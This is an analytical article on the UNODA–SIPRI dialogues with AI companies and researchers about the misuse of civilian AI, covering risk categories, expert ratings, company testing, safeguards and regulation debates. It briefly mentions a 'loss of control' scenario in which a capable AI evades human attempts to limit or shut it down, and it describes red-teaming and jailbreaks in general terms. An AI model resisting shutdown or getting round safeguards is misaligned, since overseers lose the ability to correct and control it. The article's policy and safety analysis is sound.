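# The UNODA–SIPRI dialogues with AI companies and researchers on responsible innovation

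## What the project was and how its meetings were organised

The UNODA–SIPRI dialogues were a series of meetings held from 2023 to 2025, most of them private and many online, between people who build artificial intelligence (AI) for civilian purposes and people who work on arms control. The participants discussed how civilian AI could threaten international peace and what its makers could do about it. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the part of the UN Secretariat that supports governments' work on disarmament, organised the meetings with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies weapons, conflict and arms control. The European Union funded the meetings, which were part of a larger project, "Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security", that also produced teaching materials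 and trained students.

The organisers wanted to reach the "civilian AI community", their term for the people and organisations in companies, universities and civil society that research, develop or deploy AI for non-military purposes. It includes, for example, engineers at chatbot companies and doctoral students in robotics.

### Why disarmament bodies turned to civilian AI

Diplomats had discussed AI and security for years, but almost entirely as a military question. SIPRI's *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, the project's final report of November 2025, describes how this left the misuse of civilian AI with no obvious place in either of two UN processes. Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons dealt with autonomous weapons. The negotiators of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, largely left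 out the weaponisation of civilian AI because military matters were outside their remit.

The project document, the Council of the European Union's *Promoting Responsible Innovation in AI for Peace and Security* (2022), sets out the activities the EU agreed to fund and the reasons for them. Civilian technology has been put to harmful use before, and the document gives the example of the Islamic State group, which armed recreational drones in Syria. AI is harder to track than drones, and governments struggle to control its transfer, because algorithms and data are intangible and change quickly. Private companies lead the research and want to protect their own algorithms, and the skills and equipment for repurposing AI exist all over the world. For these reasons, the document expresses doubt that existing arms control and diplomacy can cope.

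They were also concerned that people working on civilian AI were too often unaware of what the misuse of their work could mean for international security, or were hesitant to join arms control discussions. UNODA's *Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security*, the project's web page, attributes this finding to earlier work by UNODA and SIPRI, so the two bodies that ran the project had also supplied its main premise. The premise is plausible, but the project document cites no survey or other measurement for it.

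### Misuse, dual-use and responsible innovation

The project document describes the danger as the "diversion and misuse" of civilian AI by "irresponsible actors". It does not formally define these terms, but it evidently uses "diversion" to mean that civilian AI reaches people its makers did not intend it for, and "misuse" to mean that somebody uses it to cause harm. SIPRI's final report defines misuse more exactly as intentional use of a technology in a way that its creators did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful. By that definition, a company that knowingly sells a model to an army is not a victim of misuse.

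"Dual-use" has a narrow and a wide sense. According to SIPRI, the US Office of Technology Assessment coined the term in the 1990s to point out that technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. Export control officials still use it in the narrow sense, for technology with both civilian and military uses. In wider debates, it covers anything with a benign main purpose and a harmful secondary use that the developers did not intend, such as political influence operations or malicious hacking. The final report's examples, which include election interference and extortion, fit the wide sense.

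The project promoted responsible innovation as the remedy. The philosopher René von Schomberg, whose definition SIPRI cites, describes it as "a transparent, interactive process" in which innovators and the rest of society become responsive to one another. In practice, developers identify the possible risks and benefits of their work, estimate how likely and how large each one is, and use these estimates to limit or guide what they design and release. For example, a drone maker concerned about flights near sensitive sites might add geofencing, software that keeps the aircraft away from them.

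According to the final report, the approach is useful because it has no fixed rules and suits any kind of AI and any kind of risk. The report adds that it does not solve every problem, since developers who look for only one set of risks will not automatically deal with the others.

The project's scope grew over time. The 2022 text is about diversion and misuse by irresponsible actors. The final report also covers accidents and "structural risks", such as mass unemployment or a shift in power between states.

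### The Council Decision

The project's legal basis was *Council Decision (CFSP) 2022/2269*, which the Council of the European Union adopted on 18 November 2022 under the Common Foreign and Security Policy (CFSP). The Council, made up of the member states' governments, set aside EUR 1,782,285.71 for the project and allowed 36 months from the date the European Commission and UNODA concluded a funding agreement. UNODA was to carry out the project with SIPRI's support, under the responsibility of the High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief.

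The High Representative proposed the project document on 26 October 2022, and the Council attached it to its decision as an annex. The adopted annex, published in the Polish edition of the Official Journal as part of the Council of the European Union's *Decyzja Rady (WPZiB) 2022/2269* (2022), has the same topics and planned numbers of meetings as the proposal.

A clause in the first article barred the project from establishing new standards, principles or regulation, or otherwise entering areas within the competence of member states. UNODA and SIPRI could convene meetings, teach and write, but participants were not negotiating anything, which probably made it easier for companies to attend. SIPRI could still comment on regulation. The project document had presented responsible innovation as a "self-governance mechanism", but three years later SIPRI's final report concludes that self-governance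 will not be enough and that governments should coordinate internationally to secure minimum standards.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2539* (2025) later extended the project's term by three months at no extra cost. UNODA had asked in October 2025 for an extension to 31 March 2026, citing the difficulty of ensuring a diverse range of participants, in part because people from the Global South found it increasingly hard to get visas. The extra time was meant to allow, among other things, an activity for the AI and policy communities in a region of the Global South. The final report predates those months, so its figures do not include any activities held then.

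### Three strands and their prescribed topics

The planners divided the work into three strands. The first was teaching material, consisting of one handbook, about ten podcast episodes, and nine or ten blog posts. The second was a set of workshops for educators and for master's and doctoral students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The third was dialogue with industry and outside experts, and a public report to bring the findings together. The planners expected to use the materials in the meetings and to improve them as a result.

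Within the third strand, the Council's project document sets different agendas for two kinds of meeting. The multi-stakeholder dialogues were to be online meetings of experts from academia, research, the private sector and traditional arms control. The experts were to discuss first the technological trends that might create risks of diversion and misuse, then ways of reducing those risks through responsible innovation and the exchange of knowledge with other sectors, such as the biological and chemical industries. Finally, they were to consider whether a self-sustaining network of experts would be worth having, and in what form.

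The private sector roundtables, also online, had a more practical list:

- why international security and disarmament are relevant to a private company;
- the laws under which firms develop, deploy and operate AI around the world;
- how to build on the risk assessments and compliance programmes that companies already have or could adopt;
- what AI firms can learn from arms control in other industries, again with biology and chemistry as the examples.

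The planners also wanted to explore what incentives a company might have to do any of this. They named the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies together with researchers and civil society groups, as an example of whom to invite.

These agendas date from just before the subject changed. The Council adopted its decision twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The project document's example of AI misuse is deepfakes made with generative adversarial networks, an older technique for producing synthetic images. When the first dialogue met in September 2023, chatbots and image generators were in wide public use, and SIPRI's authors describe the breakthrough in generative AI as perhaps the most significant event behind the new attention to civilian AI. (They misdate ChatGPT's release to late 2023.)

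### Plan and delivery

On paper, the organisers delivered the maximum they had promised.

| Kind of meeting | Council of the European Union, plan of 2022 | SIPRI, count of November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-stakeholder dialogues, closed | Up to 7 | 7 |
| Public dialogues or panels | 2 | 2 |
| Private sector roundtables | Up to 6 | 6 |
| Workshops with students | 4 regional, 1 international | 5 |
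| Roundtables with STEM faculty | No separate number | 4 |

In the plan, the first two rows were a single figure of up to nine dialogues, two of them open to the public. The plan does not list roundtables with faculty as a separate kind of meeting, although one of its aims was to work with educators.

The organisers' notices from the time match this tally only loosely. In its 2023 notice of the meeting on 13–14 September, SIPRI called it "the first of two" multi-stakeholder dialogues, but a few lines later said the series would continue into 2024. SIPRI may have meant two dialogues in 2023, or it may have been planning a smaller series at the time. UNODA's *AI experts from around the world connect for a multi-stakeholder dialogue* (2023), about the same meeting, does not give a number of dialogues.

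The public events are also hard to match to the plan. UNODA keeps a page of project news, whose latest entry is UNODA's *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025). It lists an open dialogue in May 2024 on lessons from biotechnology, a panel in October 2024 alongside the First Committee (the UN General Assembly committee for disarmament and international security), a panel at New York University in May 2025, and a session at the AI for Good summit in Geneva that July. Any of these four could be one of the two public events in the plan. The organisers most likely counted some of them as "dissemination events", a separate type of activity for which the plan set no number.

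The sources differ on how many of the five meetings were student workshops and on when the project began. In its notices, UNODA announced a series of four workshops for students, and the fifth meeting, in New York in May 2025, brought together researchers, educators and students. The final report describes all five as workshops for graduate students. SIPRI's report dates the activities from 2022, while UNODA dates the work with practitioners from early 2023. The later date is more likely, because a 39-month term ending on 31 March 2026 must have begun around the start of 2023.

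These discrepancies are minor, but neither the final report nor UNODA's news page lists the meetings, so readers have to take the organisers' word for the tally.

### What outsiders can know about the meetings

The September 2023 dialogue took place under the Chatham House Rule, and SIPRI's report applies the same rule to views from the company roundtables and the 2024 dialogues. The rule lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who attended. Company employees can therefore speak without committing their employers, but people who did not attend cannot tell whether a view came from one firm or several, or whether the person who expressed it had any authority to act on it.

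The public notices add little detail. Only the first of the seven closed dialogues has an entry on UNODA's news page, and its few paragraphs give the number of experts (fifteen), the length of the meeting (two days) and a list of themes. Two of the roundtables on education also have public notices. UNODA describes one held in Lisbon in June 2024, and FARI's *Responsible Innovation and the education of future AI practitioners*, from a Brussels AI conference, announces the purpose of another that lasted two hours. The fullest account of any discussion is UNODA's notice of the First Committee panel, a public event attended by more than 60 people. The notice names the speakers and summarises what each said.

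Even less information is publicly available about the six company roundtables. UNODA's page has no entry on any of them, and the final report cites no separate summary and only mentions them in scattered places. According to one note, a series of closed online roundtables with major AI companies took place in spring 2025, and the main text mentions an online roundtable with small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). The report does not explain how the six meetings were divided between large and small companies. It names several companies with which the authors "engaged" during the project, but that word could cover an interview or a podcast as well as a roundtable.

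Most of what follows therefore depends on the final report. Vincent Boulanin and Jules Palayer of SIPRI and Charles Ovink of UNODA wrote it, and they also organised the meetings it draws on. They thank more than 200 experts from academia, industry, governments and international organisations who contributed at different stages, but do not break that number down by sector or meeting. They state that the findings are theirs alone and do not necessarily reflect the views of those experts, SIPRI, UNODA or the EU.

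The report was written to map the risks of civilian AI and recommend responses. It combines the meetings with a large amount of desk research, so it is not a record of proceedings. Two of its 123 notes give the closed meetings as the source of a view. Elsewhere, readers have to judge from the wording whether a view came from participants. Statements that company representatives "pointed out" something, or that SMEs "commonly reported" it, relay participants' views, though usually without indicating how many held them. The claim that self-governance will not be sufficient is the report's own conclusion, and some of the companies consulted would dispute it.

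A fuller record should exist, because the Council's decision obliges UNODA and SIPRI to submit joint reports every quarter. Those reports would be the natural place to look for dates and attendance. The decision also makes them the basis for the Council's evaluation of the project. Since the organisers write these reports too, the evaluation starts from their own account of the meetings.

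## The expert dialogues on how civilian AI could be misused

On 13 and 14 September 2023, fifteen experts from industry, academia, civil society and government met online for the first of the project's closed dialogues. According to UNODA, they mapped ways people might misuse peaceful AI research and looked at technologies of particular concern. They also discussed how aware the civilian AI community was of the danger and how much it was doing about it.

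The group flagged structural risks, which arise from how companies and researchers develop AI rather than from any one person's use of it. It also flagged a convergence of physical, digital and political risks. UNODA gives no example, but a criminal who shut down a power company's computers and then spread fake government messages about the blackout would cause all three kinds of harm. The experts also saw a need to educate AI practitioners much more broadly about risks to international peace and security. Neither UNODA's notice nor SIPRI's lists the misuse scenarios, which would probably have been the most useful product of the two days.

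In the last post on the project's blog, *Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security*, Ovink writes that the seven dialogues covered different risks and different aspects of governance.

### Misuse, accidents and structural risks

SIPRI's authors sort the risks by cause, using a common division into misuse, accidental and structural risks. Misuse requires somebody who intends it.

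Accidents can happen without such a person. Some come from technical failure, as when chatbots' errors pile up online and make it harder for people to tell what is true. The authors worry about what would happen if a cyberattack then paralysed a country whose public no longer trusted official information about who was to blame. Other accidents happen when a system works as designed. Social media algorithms successfully picked content for each user, which the authors think worsened political polarisation. They also class "loss of control" as an accident. In this much-disputed scenario, a highly capable AI system evades human attempts to limit it or shut it down.

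Structural risks come from the effect of AI's progress on whole economies and societies. The authors describe four:

- Very capable AI could shift power within and between states, for example by destroying jobs or speeding up one country's military research.
- People could come to depend on AI so heavily that they lose skills and moral judgement, which would make them easier to manipulate.
- AI's demand for minerals, energy, water and cheap labour could feed unrest and conflict, especially in the Global South.
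- Either releasing advanced models openly or restricting them could upset relations between states.

The scheme seems to have changed before the final report. At the First Committee event in October 2024, according to UNODA, Boulanin listed accidental risks from design failures, political risks from misuse, and physical risks, including those from military robotics. That list mixes the cause of a harm with the domain where it occurs. The final report classifies cause and domain separately, so an election deepfake is misuse by cause and political by domain.

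### Three cases of misuse

SIPRI gives one real case from each of three domains. The political case is Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election. In the last days of the campaign, when parties were supposed to stop discussing the election in the media, an AI-generated audio clip appeared online in which the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss electoral fraud. The candidate quickly denied it was real, but it spread widely and he lost to a Russia-friendly rival. SIPRI notes that people still dispute whether the clip decided the election, and that nobody has firmly established that Russia was directly involved in making it.

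The cyber case comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In August 2025 the company reported that criminals had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to plan and carry out parts of an extortion scheme. The AI chose which data to steal, set the ransom amounts and wrote threatening notes.

Commercial drones are the example from the physical domain. Drones for farming or photography increasingly come with software that lets them navigate on their own and track people or objects, and armed forces and armed groups have been quick to exploit it. DJI, the leading manufacturer, says it opposes any weaponisation of its products, but fighters have used them on a massive scale in Ukraine.

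These cases vary in strength as evidence. The drones have the clearest connection to war, but the authors do not separate what AI adds from what a cheap flying camera could do without it. The extortion scheme shows AI doing work that would otherwise have needed skilled people, though its motive was money and its link to international peace is indirect. In Slovakia the political stakes were high, but the effect is unknown.

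### Non-state actors and proliferation

The authors concede that people can turn almost anything to violent ends, and give the example of Toyota's pick-up trucks, which became the Islamic State group's favourite vehicle ten years ago. They argue that AI is different because it puts sophisticated operations within reach of people with little money or skill, and lets them work at a much larger scale. It might also create new ways to cause harm, and they cite an experiment that showed how generative AI could design new toxic molecules.

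On the project's blog, Ludovic Righetti and Vincent Boulanin describe how robotics could contribute to proliferation, meaning that more states and groups acquire weapons or the means to make them. Open designs, free software and off-the-shelf parts make it fairly easy to build a robotic weapon at home. They think the misuse of open robotics research is more likely to cause harm than the misuse of nuclear or biological research, because nuclear and biological work needs far more resources. They give no figures for this comparison, which covers only likelihood. A biological attack could kill far more people than a home-made drone.

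For the same blog, Samuel Segun, of the Global Centre on AI Governance, collected cases of terrorists using AI. In 2023 a group supporting Islamic State produced a guide to protecting one's identity with generative AI tools. Tech Against Terrorism, which monitors extremist material, has archived more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from terrorists and violent extremists. These cases are evidence that terrorists use AI for propaganda and concealment, but not that they use it to make new weapons.

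### The debate over open release

Segun mainly discusses open-source AI, by which he means models that anyone can download, change and pass on. SIPRI describes two opposing fears about it. One is that companies that release their most advanced models openly may help armies and malicious groups everywhere, for instance by making it easier to weaponise commercial drones or give them cyber capabilities. The other is that if companies or governments restrict access, countries without advanced AI may feel strategically inferior and respond with trade measures or destabilising weapons programmes.

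The paper argues that both fears are plausible because both effects have already begun. People have misused open-source AI. The United States has also restricted China's access to certain AI chips, and China responded with, among other things, a UN General Assembly resolution criticising multilateral export controls. The chip example is weaker than it looks because it concerns hardware and a restriction imposed by a government. A company that keeps its own model private might not provoke the same reaction.

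The blog gives more space to the benefits of openness than to the dangers raised in these two arguments. Segun points out that open models are cheap and adaptable and that outsiders can inspect them, while Righetti and Boulanin write that losing open platforms would devastate robotics research. Segun suggests keeping some high-risk models partly or fully closed. Righetti and Boulanin suggest graduated access, under which users of sensitive code might have to identify themselves and state their purpose.

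The evidence does not include a comparison of the harm people do with open and closed models. Segun acknowledges that terrorists did not necessarily use open models for the material in the archive, and he wrongly lists OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 as open-source, although the company never released them for download. There is still good reason to expect a difference. A company can monitor a model that runs on its own computers and cut off people who abuse it, but it cannot do this once they have their own copy.

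### How the experts rated the dangers

In a series of dialogues, experts from government, academia, civil society and industry rated their concern about the use of AI in each domain from 0 (lowest) to 5 (highest). Nobody chose 0 or 1. The last column shows averages calculated from SIPRI's counts.

| Domain | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Answers | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
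| Political | 0 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 15 | 4.9 |
| Cyber | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 15 | 4.4 |
| Physical | 1 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 14 | 3.7 |

The experts then chose one of three descriptions of the latest generative AI's effect in each domain. It could be "game-changing" because it introduced new threats. It could mainly expand existing threats, for example by letting more people carry out an attack or exposing more targets. Or it could change the typical character of threats, for example by making attacks more effective or harder to trace.

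| Domain | New threats | Expanded threats | Changed character | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber | 9 | 4 | 1 | 14 |
| Political | 8 | 6 | 1 | 15 |
| Physical | 3 | 5 | 3 | 11 |

The authors conclude that participants generally saw political misuse as the most pressing risk, and the vote counts support this. They also conclude that experts most often saw a transformative effect in the cyber domain, though they add that views on the political domain were similar. The two domains differ by a single vote, which is too little to rank them. The PDF also includes answers to a question the authors do not discuss, about what the international community's primary concern should be. Political uses received ten votes, cyberattacks six and physical attacks five. These add up to 21 votes, so some people probably chose more than one answer.

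The final report does not give the date of the exercise or the number of respondents. According to a note, the questions follow a framework from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues. At least fifteen people must have answered, the same number as attended the September 2023 dialogue. The organisers may have put the questions to that group, although the phrase "a series of dialogues" suggests more than one session. The date matters because "the latest advances" in generative AI were quite different in 2023 and 2025.

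The wording of the questions also makes the answers hard to interpret. The questions were meant to measure how severe experts thought misuse would be, but they asked about concern, and a person can be very concerned about something either because it is likely or because it would be terrible. The political question covered surveillance as well as deception and persuasion, so a respondent worried about governments spying on their citizens would have given the same 5 as one worried about deepfakes.

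The three descriptions also overlap. Anthropic's extortion case can illustrate this, although the authors do not use it that way. Someone who thinks that an AI choosing the data and setting the ransom is a new kind of attack would pick "new threats". Someone who focuses on how few skilled people the criminals needed would pick "expanded threats". The threatening notes would count as a change in character if they frightened victims into paying more often. The authors comment that AI boosted criminals who would otherwise have needed more skill and staff, which fits "expanded threats" best, yet most of the experts chose "new threats" for the cyber domain.

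The 2024 elections offer one check on the ratings. Many analysts had expected AI to disrupt them, but SIPRI's authors write that it did not seem to affect the results dramatically, partly because of precautions by industry and policymakers. If they are right, the experts' near-unanimous alarm about political misuse was reasonable, but the lack of a dramatic effect could also mean that the alarm was exaggerated.

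### Familiarity bias

When participants discussed the results, the authors noticed what they call "familiarity bias," the tendency of experts to judge a risk's novelty and severity from the standpoint of their own field. AI experts stressed what AI newly made possible, while specialists in a particular domain compared AI with earlier technologies in that domain and tended to find the change smaller.

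The authors see the same split in the literature on biological weapons. AI researchers typically worry that a model could give people the knowledge they lack to design, acquire and use such weapons. Biosecurity experts reply that an attacker also needs intent, practical capability and money, and that past state programmes found biological weapons neither easy nor cheap to produce. They think a model that lists the steps for making a dangerous pathogen does not by itself change the situation much.

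"Bias" may be an unfair word for this, because the biosecurity experts are making a factual claim about what stops attackers. Tests could show whether AI helps attackers overcome the practical obstacles as well as get the information. Readers cannot tell from the ratings whether profession explains the disagreement, because SIPRI does not break them down by field.

Experts disagreed much more about accidental and structural risks. The authors think this is because assessing these risks requires guessing how fast AI will improve and how quickly people will adopt it. Some experts, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, expected progress to slow because of limits in training data, computing power or current methods. Others argued that even rapid progress would take decades to transform the economy, because regulation and habit slow adoption.

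Geography and funding also influence which risks experts study. Concern about loss of control or mass job replacement reportedly comes mostly from experts and organisations in the Global North, while experts who are from the Global South or study it often put present inequality and ecological damage first. Philanthropic funders have spent heavily on research on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, by some accounts $110–130 million in 2024. Critics say this draws researchers away from more immediate harms.

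### The webinar on lessons from biology

SIPRI also hosted a public webinar with UNODA on 24 April 2024 on what the AI community could learn from best practices in biosafety and biosecurity. Biosafety means preventing accidental exposure or release, and biosecurity means preventing theft and deliberate misuse. The comparison suits AI well because AI can also cause harm through accidents or deliberate misuse.

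UNODA's news entry on the webinar, dated a month later, lists Eleonore Pauwels, Rik Bleijs and Clarissa Rios among the speakers. They discussed risks where AI and biotechnology meet, and strategies for reducing them. The entry links to a recording, but neither organiser's notice records which practices the speakers recommended or whether they thought these would work for AI. Rios is apparently the Clarissa Rios Rojas who moderated *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence*, a February 2026 webinar on the Biological Weapons Convention from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. That webinar dealt with reducing biological risks from AI while preserving peaceful uses of biotechnology.

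On the project's blog, Righetti and Boulanin point to one practice from biology: bioRxiv and medRxiv, websites where scientists share papers before peer review, screen submissions for biosecurity and health risks. They write that robotics has little comparable guidance.

### Whether disagreement stands in the way of action

SIPRI concludes that disagreement over which risks matter most is not a fundamental obstacle to policy. It argues that experts have disagreed over every major technology, and that those it consulted shared the goal of responsible development. It also denies that work on one risk must take away from work on another, citing Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind, who argues for addressing known and speculative risks at the same time. It sees responsible innovation as, at some level, a common solution.

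This is convincing where one measure helps against several risks. A company that tests a model before release may find both a way to misuse it and a fault that could cause an accident, and it can act on both without first deciding which is worse. A 2025 workshop on AI and biosecurity gives this view some support. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures*, an account of the workshop by the US research organisation RAND, reports that experts favoured mitigation even when nobody could fully quantify the risk.

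Participants in the same workshop wanted to move from broad hypothetical scenarios to measurable indicators. According to RAND, they strongly supported "if-then" rules, which tie a specific danger sign to a response fixed in advance. People have to agree on the danger sign before they can use such a rule, and the AI researchers and biosecurity experts in SIPRI's account would probably choose different ones.

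Limited funding is a harder problem for the paper's claim. The paper itself says that decision-makers need to know which risks deserve the most attention, and that experts differ over where to direct resources. A funder with a fixed budget cannot spend the same dollar on both loss-of-control research and work on election deepfakes. The shared goal does little to settle that choice, because almost anyone willing to attend a dialogue on responsible innovation would endorse it.

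The experts disagree about whether releasing a model openly is more dangerous than withholding it. A careful developer can list the dangers of each choice, but must still decide which are worse. Even a responsible developer can do little on its own about rivalry between states or the worldwide demand for minerals.

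## The closed roundtables with AI companies

The six private sector roundtables gave UNODA and SIPRI a chance to ask AI companies how they decide what to release, and to whom, when they launch a product. SIPRI's final report explicitly draws on these meetings to discuss why major companies do not publish more about their safety tests, what kind of regulation they prefer, and how small companies cope with risk assessment.

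The report dates the discussions of regulation to spring 2025 but gives no date for the SME roundtable or for the "closed-door dialogue" with major companies about transparency, which may have been one of the spring 2025 meetings. Companies engaged during the project include Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Anthropic and the robot maker Boston Dynamics, though for Boston Dynamics the report cites an April 2024 episode of the project's podcast rather than a roundtable.

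### How companies test for dangerous abilities

Much of the report's account of company practice comes from published documents. One important source was the Frontier Model Forum, a membership organisation that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. According to SIPRI, companies mostly use two methods to find out what a model could do if someone misused it.

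Benchmarking works like a standardised exam. Specialists in a field such as biosecurity write a large set of questions and answers, ranging from undergraduate material to public facts that only specialists would recognise. The company puts the questions to the model, and another AI program can mark the answers. When the subject involves classified knowledge, companies work with governments, as Anthropic did with US officials in 2024 on nuclear information.

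The scores make it easy to compare models, but they depend on the quality and completeness of the questions, and they are a poor measure of the depth of a model's knowledge. If the questions and answers were already in the training data, the model may just be repeating them, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. Gaps in the questions would make it look safer than it is. An exam also cannot settle the dispute described earlier between AI researchers and biosecurity experts over how much knowledge alone helps an attacker.

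In red-teaming, a term from cybersecurity, experts or another AI try to draw harmful answers out of the model and follow up on whatever works. They also try "jailbreaks", inputs designed to get around its safeguards. The company can fix a weakness and then repeat the attack to see whether the fix holds. Microsoft red-teams its models with its own staff, while OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with outside specialists. Some companies have tried having AI do the red-teaming. Supporters say it is faster and more consistent than people, but researchers still debate whether it is wise to rely on it.

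SIPRI's authors list several weaknesses of red-teaming:

- It takes a lot of time and people, and the results depend on who does it. OpenAI found that the experts who tested GPT-4 varied in creativity, motivation and ability.
- Researchers have no shared standards for doing it safely and well, particularly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Some testers need a security clearance. Others have one from their employer but may not use what they know.
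- Companies' terms of service discourage outsiders from testing released models on their own initiative, or make it practically impossible.

(The only source the authors cite for their list of weaknesses is an OpenAI article from March 2022, a year before GPT-4's release, so the GPT-4 finding must come from somewhere else.)

Testers also fail to anticipate what people will do. With GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI focused on malicious software and misleading political content. It did not expect people to use the models to promote a dubious medical product or to role-play racist fantasies.

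Even with a good test, the company still has to decide how much danger is too much. The Frontier Model Forum has noted that it is hard to say when a model "significantly" improves someone's ability to develop a biological weapon. The paper adds that AI agents, which can act for long periods without direct human guidance, need their own tests and safeguards.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Companies use the test results to choose safeguards, which SIPRI divides into design measures and deployment measures. Design measures change the system itself. For example, a chatbot developer can filter harmful material out of the training data and add a filter that checks answers before users see them.

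Deployment measures limit who can use a finished product and how. A company can ask for an email address or government ID, admit only certified users, block certain locations or cap the number of requests. It can also monitor use and enforce an acceptable-use policy. A customer who breaks the policy might lose their licence or stop receiving software upgrades.

The companies said these measures had enabled them to detect or quickly stop many forms of misuse. They also acknowledged that they could not foresee every way people would try to misuse a product or get around its restrictions. Both statements are believable, but the first is hard to evaluate because the report does not give the number of attempts the companies caught, and the companies could not have counted the ones they missed.

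Safeguards also make products worse for legitimate users. Output filters often block harmless requests because they react too strongly to certain words. A filter meant to stop poisoners could also block a novelist writing about a poisoning. Filters can also slow down answers, because they often involve running another AI system alongside the main one. The paper therefore describes misuse prevention as partly an engineering problem, because companies have to experiment and sometimes invent new methods. Boston Dynamics, for example, developed its own way of detecting when somebody has armed one of its robot dogs, fired a weapon from it, or taken it somewhere with gunfire.

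### The dispute over transparency

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, many leading AI companies committed to publishing safety frameworks, which describe how they manage the risks of advanced models. SIPRI researchers found the published information very general, with few technical details about, for example, how companies test whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Independent experts have asked companies to disclose what they test, how they test it, and how the results affect their decisions.

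In the closed dialogue, several company representatives replied that they had to consider information hazards, meaning true information whose publication could help someone do harm. If a company explained its evaluations or safeguards in too much detail, an attacker could use that detail to get around them. The representatives said their companies preferred to share such information only with one another and with relevant government agencies, such as national AI safety and security institutes. They considered the Frontier Model Forum the most useful place for companies to exchange information, and thought the national institutes could provide formal reporting channels and security expertise.

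The information hazard argument is stronger for some details than for others. Publishing the answers to a bioweapons benchmark, or the exact rules of a filter, could help an attacker. An attacker would probably gain much less from learning whether outside experts took part, or whether testing finished before the release. SIPRI recommends that companies disclose how much they rely on outside experts and governments, which they should be able to do without revealing anything dangerous.

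The companies' preferred arrangement would also leave out many governments. According to the paper, many states lack the staff or infrastructure to assess AI risks themselves. A country without an institute would have to trust the companies, or another country's officials, about a model its own population uses.

### What smaller companies asked for

The SMEs commonly told SIPRI and UNODA that they seldom prioritized dual-use concerns and that the major companies were much better placed to deal with them. Large US companies can hire safety and ethics teams, and even biologists and chemists to assess their models. SMEs, which make up the largest share of the AI industry in Europe, typically have little or no money for detecting and preventing misuse.

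At their online roundtable, SME representatives asked for formal risk management frameworks designed for companies of their size. These could be checklists, self-assessments and basic customer screening procedures, which a company could use without a compliance department.

Governments or industry bodies could meet this modest request cheaply. Customer screening looks especially useful for a company that sells drones or robots, since it may have only a few hundred buyers and can ask each of them what the product is for. A checklist helps less with unfamiliar dangers, because it can only include those somebody has already thought of. The interviews with SMEs also suggest that many lack the vocabulary to connect their work to international security, so they might struggle to answer even a simple questionnaire well.

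### The public panel in New York

Industry also met some of its critics in public at the First Committee side event of 18 October 2024, which Ovink moderated (UNODA, 2024).

Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, said companies were prepared to adopt responsible practices. He pointed to the US government's recent work with major AI firms on safety, security and trust as evidence that industry accepted the need for regulatory limits. Kerstin Vignard, of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, challenged the idea that innovation is inherently fragile or beneficial, and called for robust regulatory standards. She also said many researchers did not know that people working on governance wanted to cooperate with them.

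Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, discussed the difficulties of automating AI safety and argued that different sectors needed to talk to each other to establish shared values. Boulanin named the EU's AI Act and the California AI Transparency Act as significant recent advances. Boulanin helped to run the project and Stoyanovich sat on its advisory board, so the panel was not entirely independent of it.

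According to UNODA, the panellists agreed that AI needs regulatory oversight, but this agreement did not settle who should regulate it or how strictly.

### Who should make the rules, and how binding they should be

In the spring 2025 roundtables, the largest companies indicated that they strongly preferred light regulation by national governments to regulation through bodies such as the UN. They accepted that international coordination makes rules more consistent and closes loopholes, but doubted that a UN-led process could be flexible and responsive enough. According to SIPRI, large companies typically consider themselves best placed to develop safety protocols because of their technical expertise. They also fear that heavy regulation would slow innovation and help competitors in less regulated countries.

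In the 2024 multi-stakeholder dialogues, academics and civil society representatives attributed the companies' reluctance partly to a wish to stay flexible and avoid the cost of compliance. People working on AI in countries that develop or deploy little of it seemed more favourable to international rules. Many saw such rules as the only way to correct some of the structural risks that affect the Global South most.

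The same division appeared over the form of the rules, with companies favouring voluntary pledges and academics and civil society groups more often wanting regulation with clear enforcement. The companies' fear about less regulated countries is also one of the better arguments for international rules, because a common minimum would remove much of the advantage of moving elsewhere. Their doubts about the UN's speed are harder to answer, and in September 2025 the United States rejected international oversight of AI at the General Assembly.

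SIPRI agrees with the critics that governments need to act. It describes responsible innovation as a collective action problem, in which everyone would benefit from cooperation but each participant has a reason not to cooperate. Suppose two companies would both be better off if both spent three more months testing their models. If only one waits, it loses customers, so each has a reason to release early. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, whom SIPRI describes as safety researchers from OpenAI, warned of this in *The role of cooperation in responsible AI development* (2019).

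As evidence, the authors say that ChatGPT's release reportedly led companies including Google and Anthropic to release their own models sooner. They also say that Meta and YouTube loosened restrictions on their AI systems in 2025, but two of the three articles they cite are about fact-checking and the moderation of users' posts and videos rather than restrictions on AI systems.

The argument is a convincing reason for minimum standards, though competition does not always make companies less careful. The paper reports that leading companies routinely use safeguards, many of which no law required when the companies introduced them. The argument also does not show that the standards must come from the UN. A large market such as the EU can bind every company that wants to sell there.

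### What EU law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. SIPRI's claim that companies face no financial sanctions for non-compliance because the code's requirements are voluntary therefore needs correcting.

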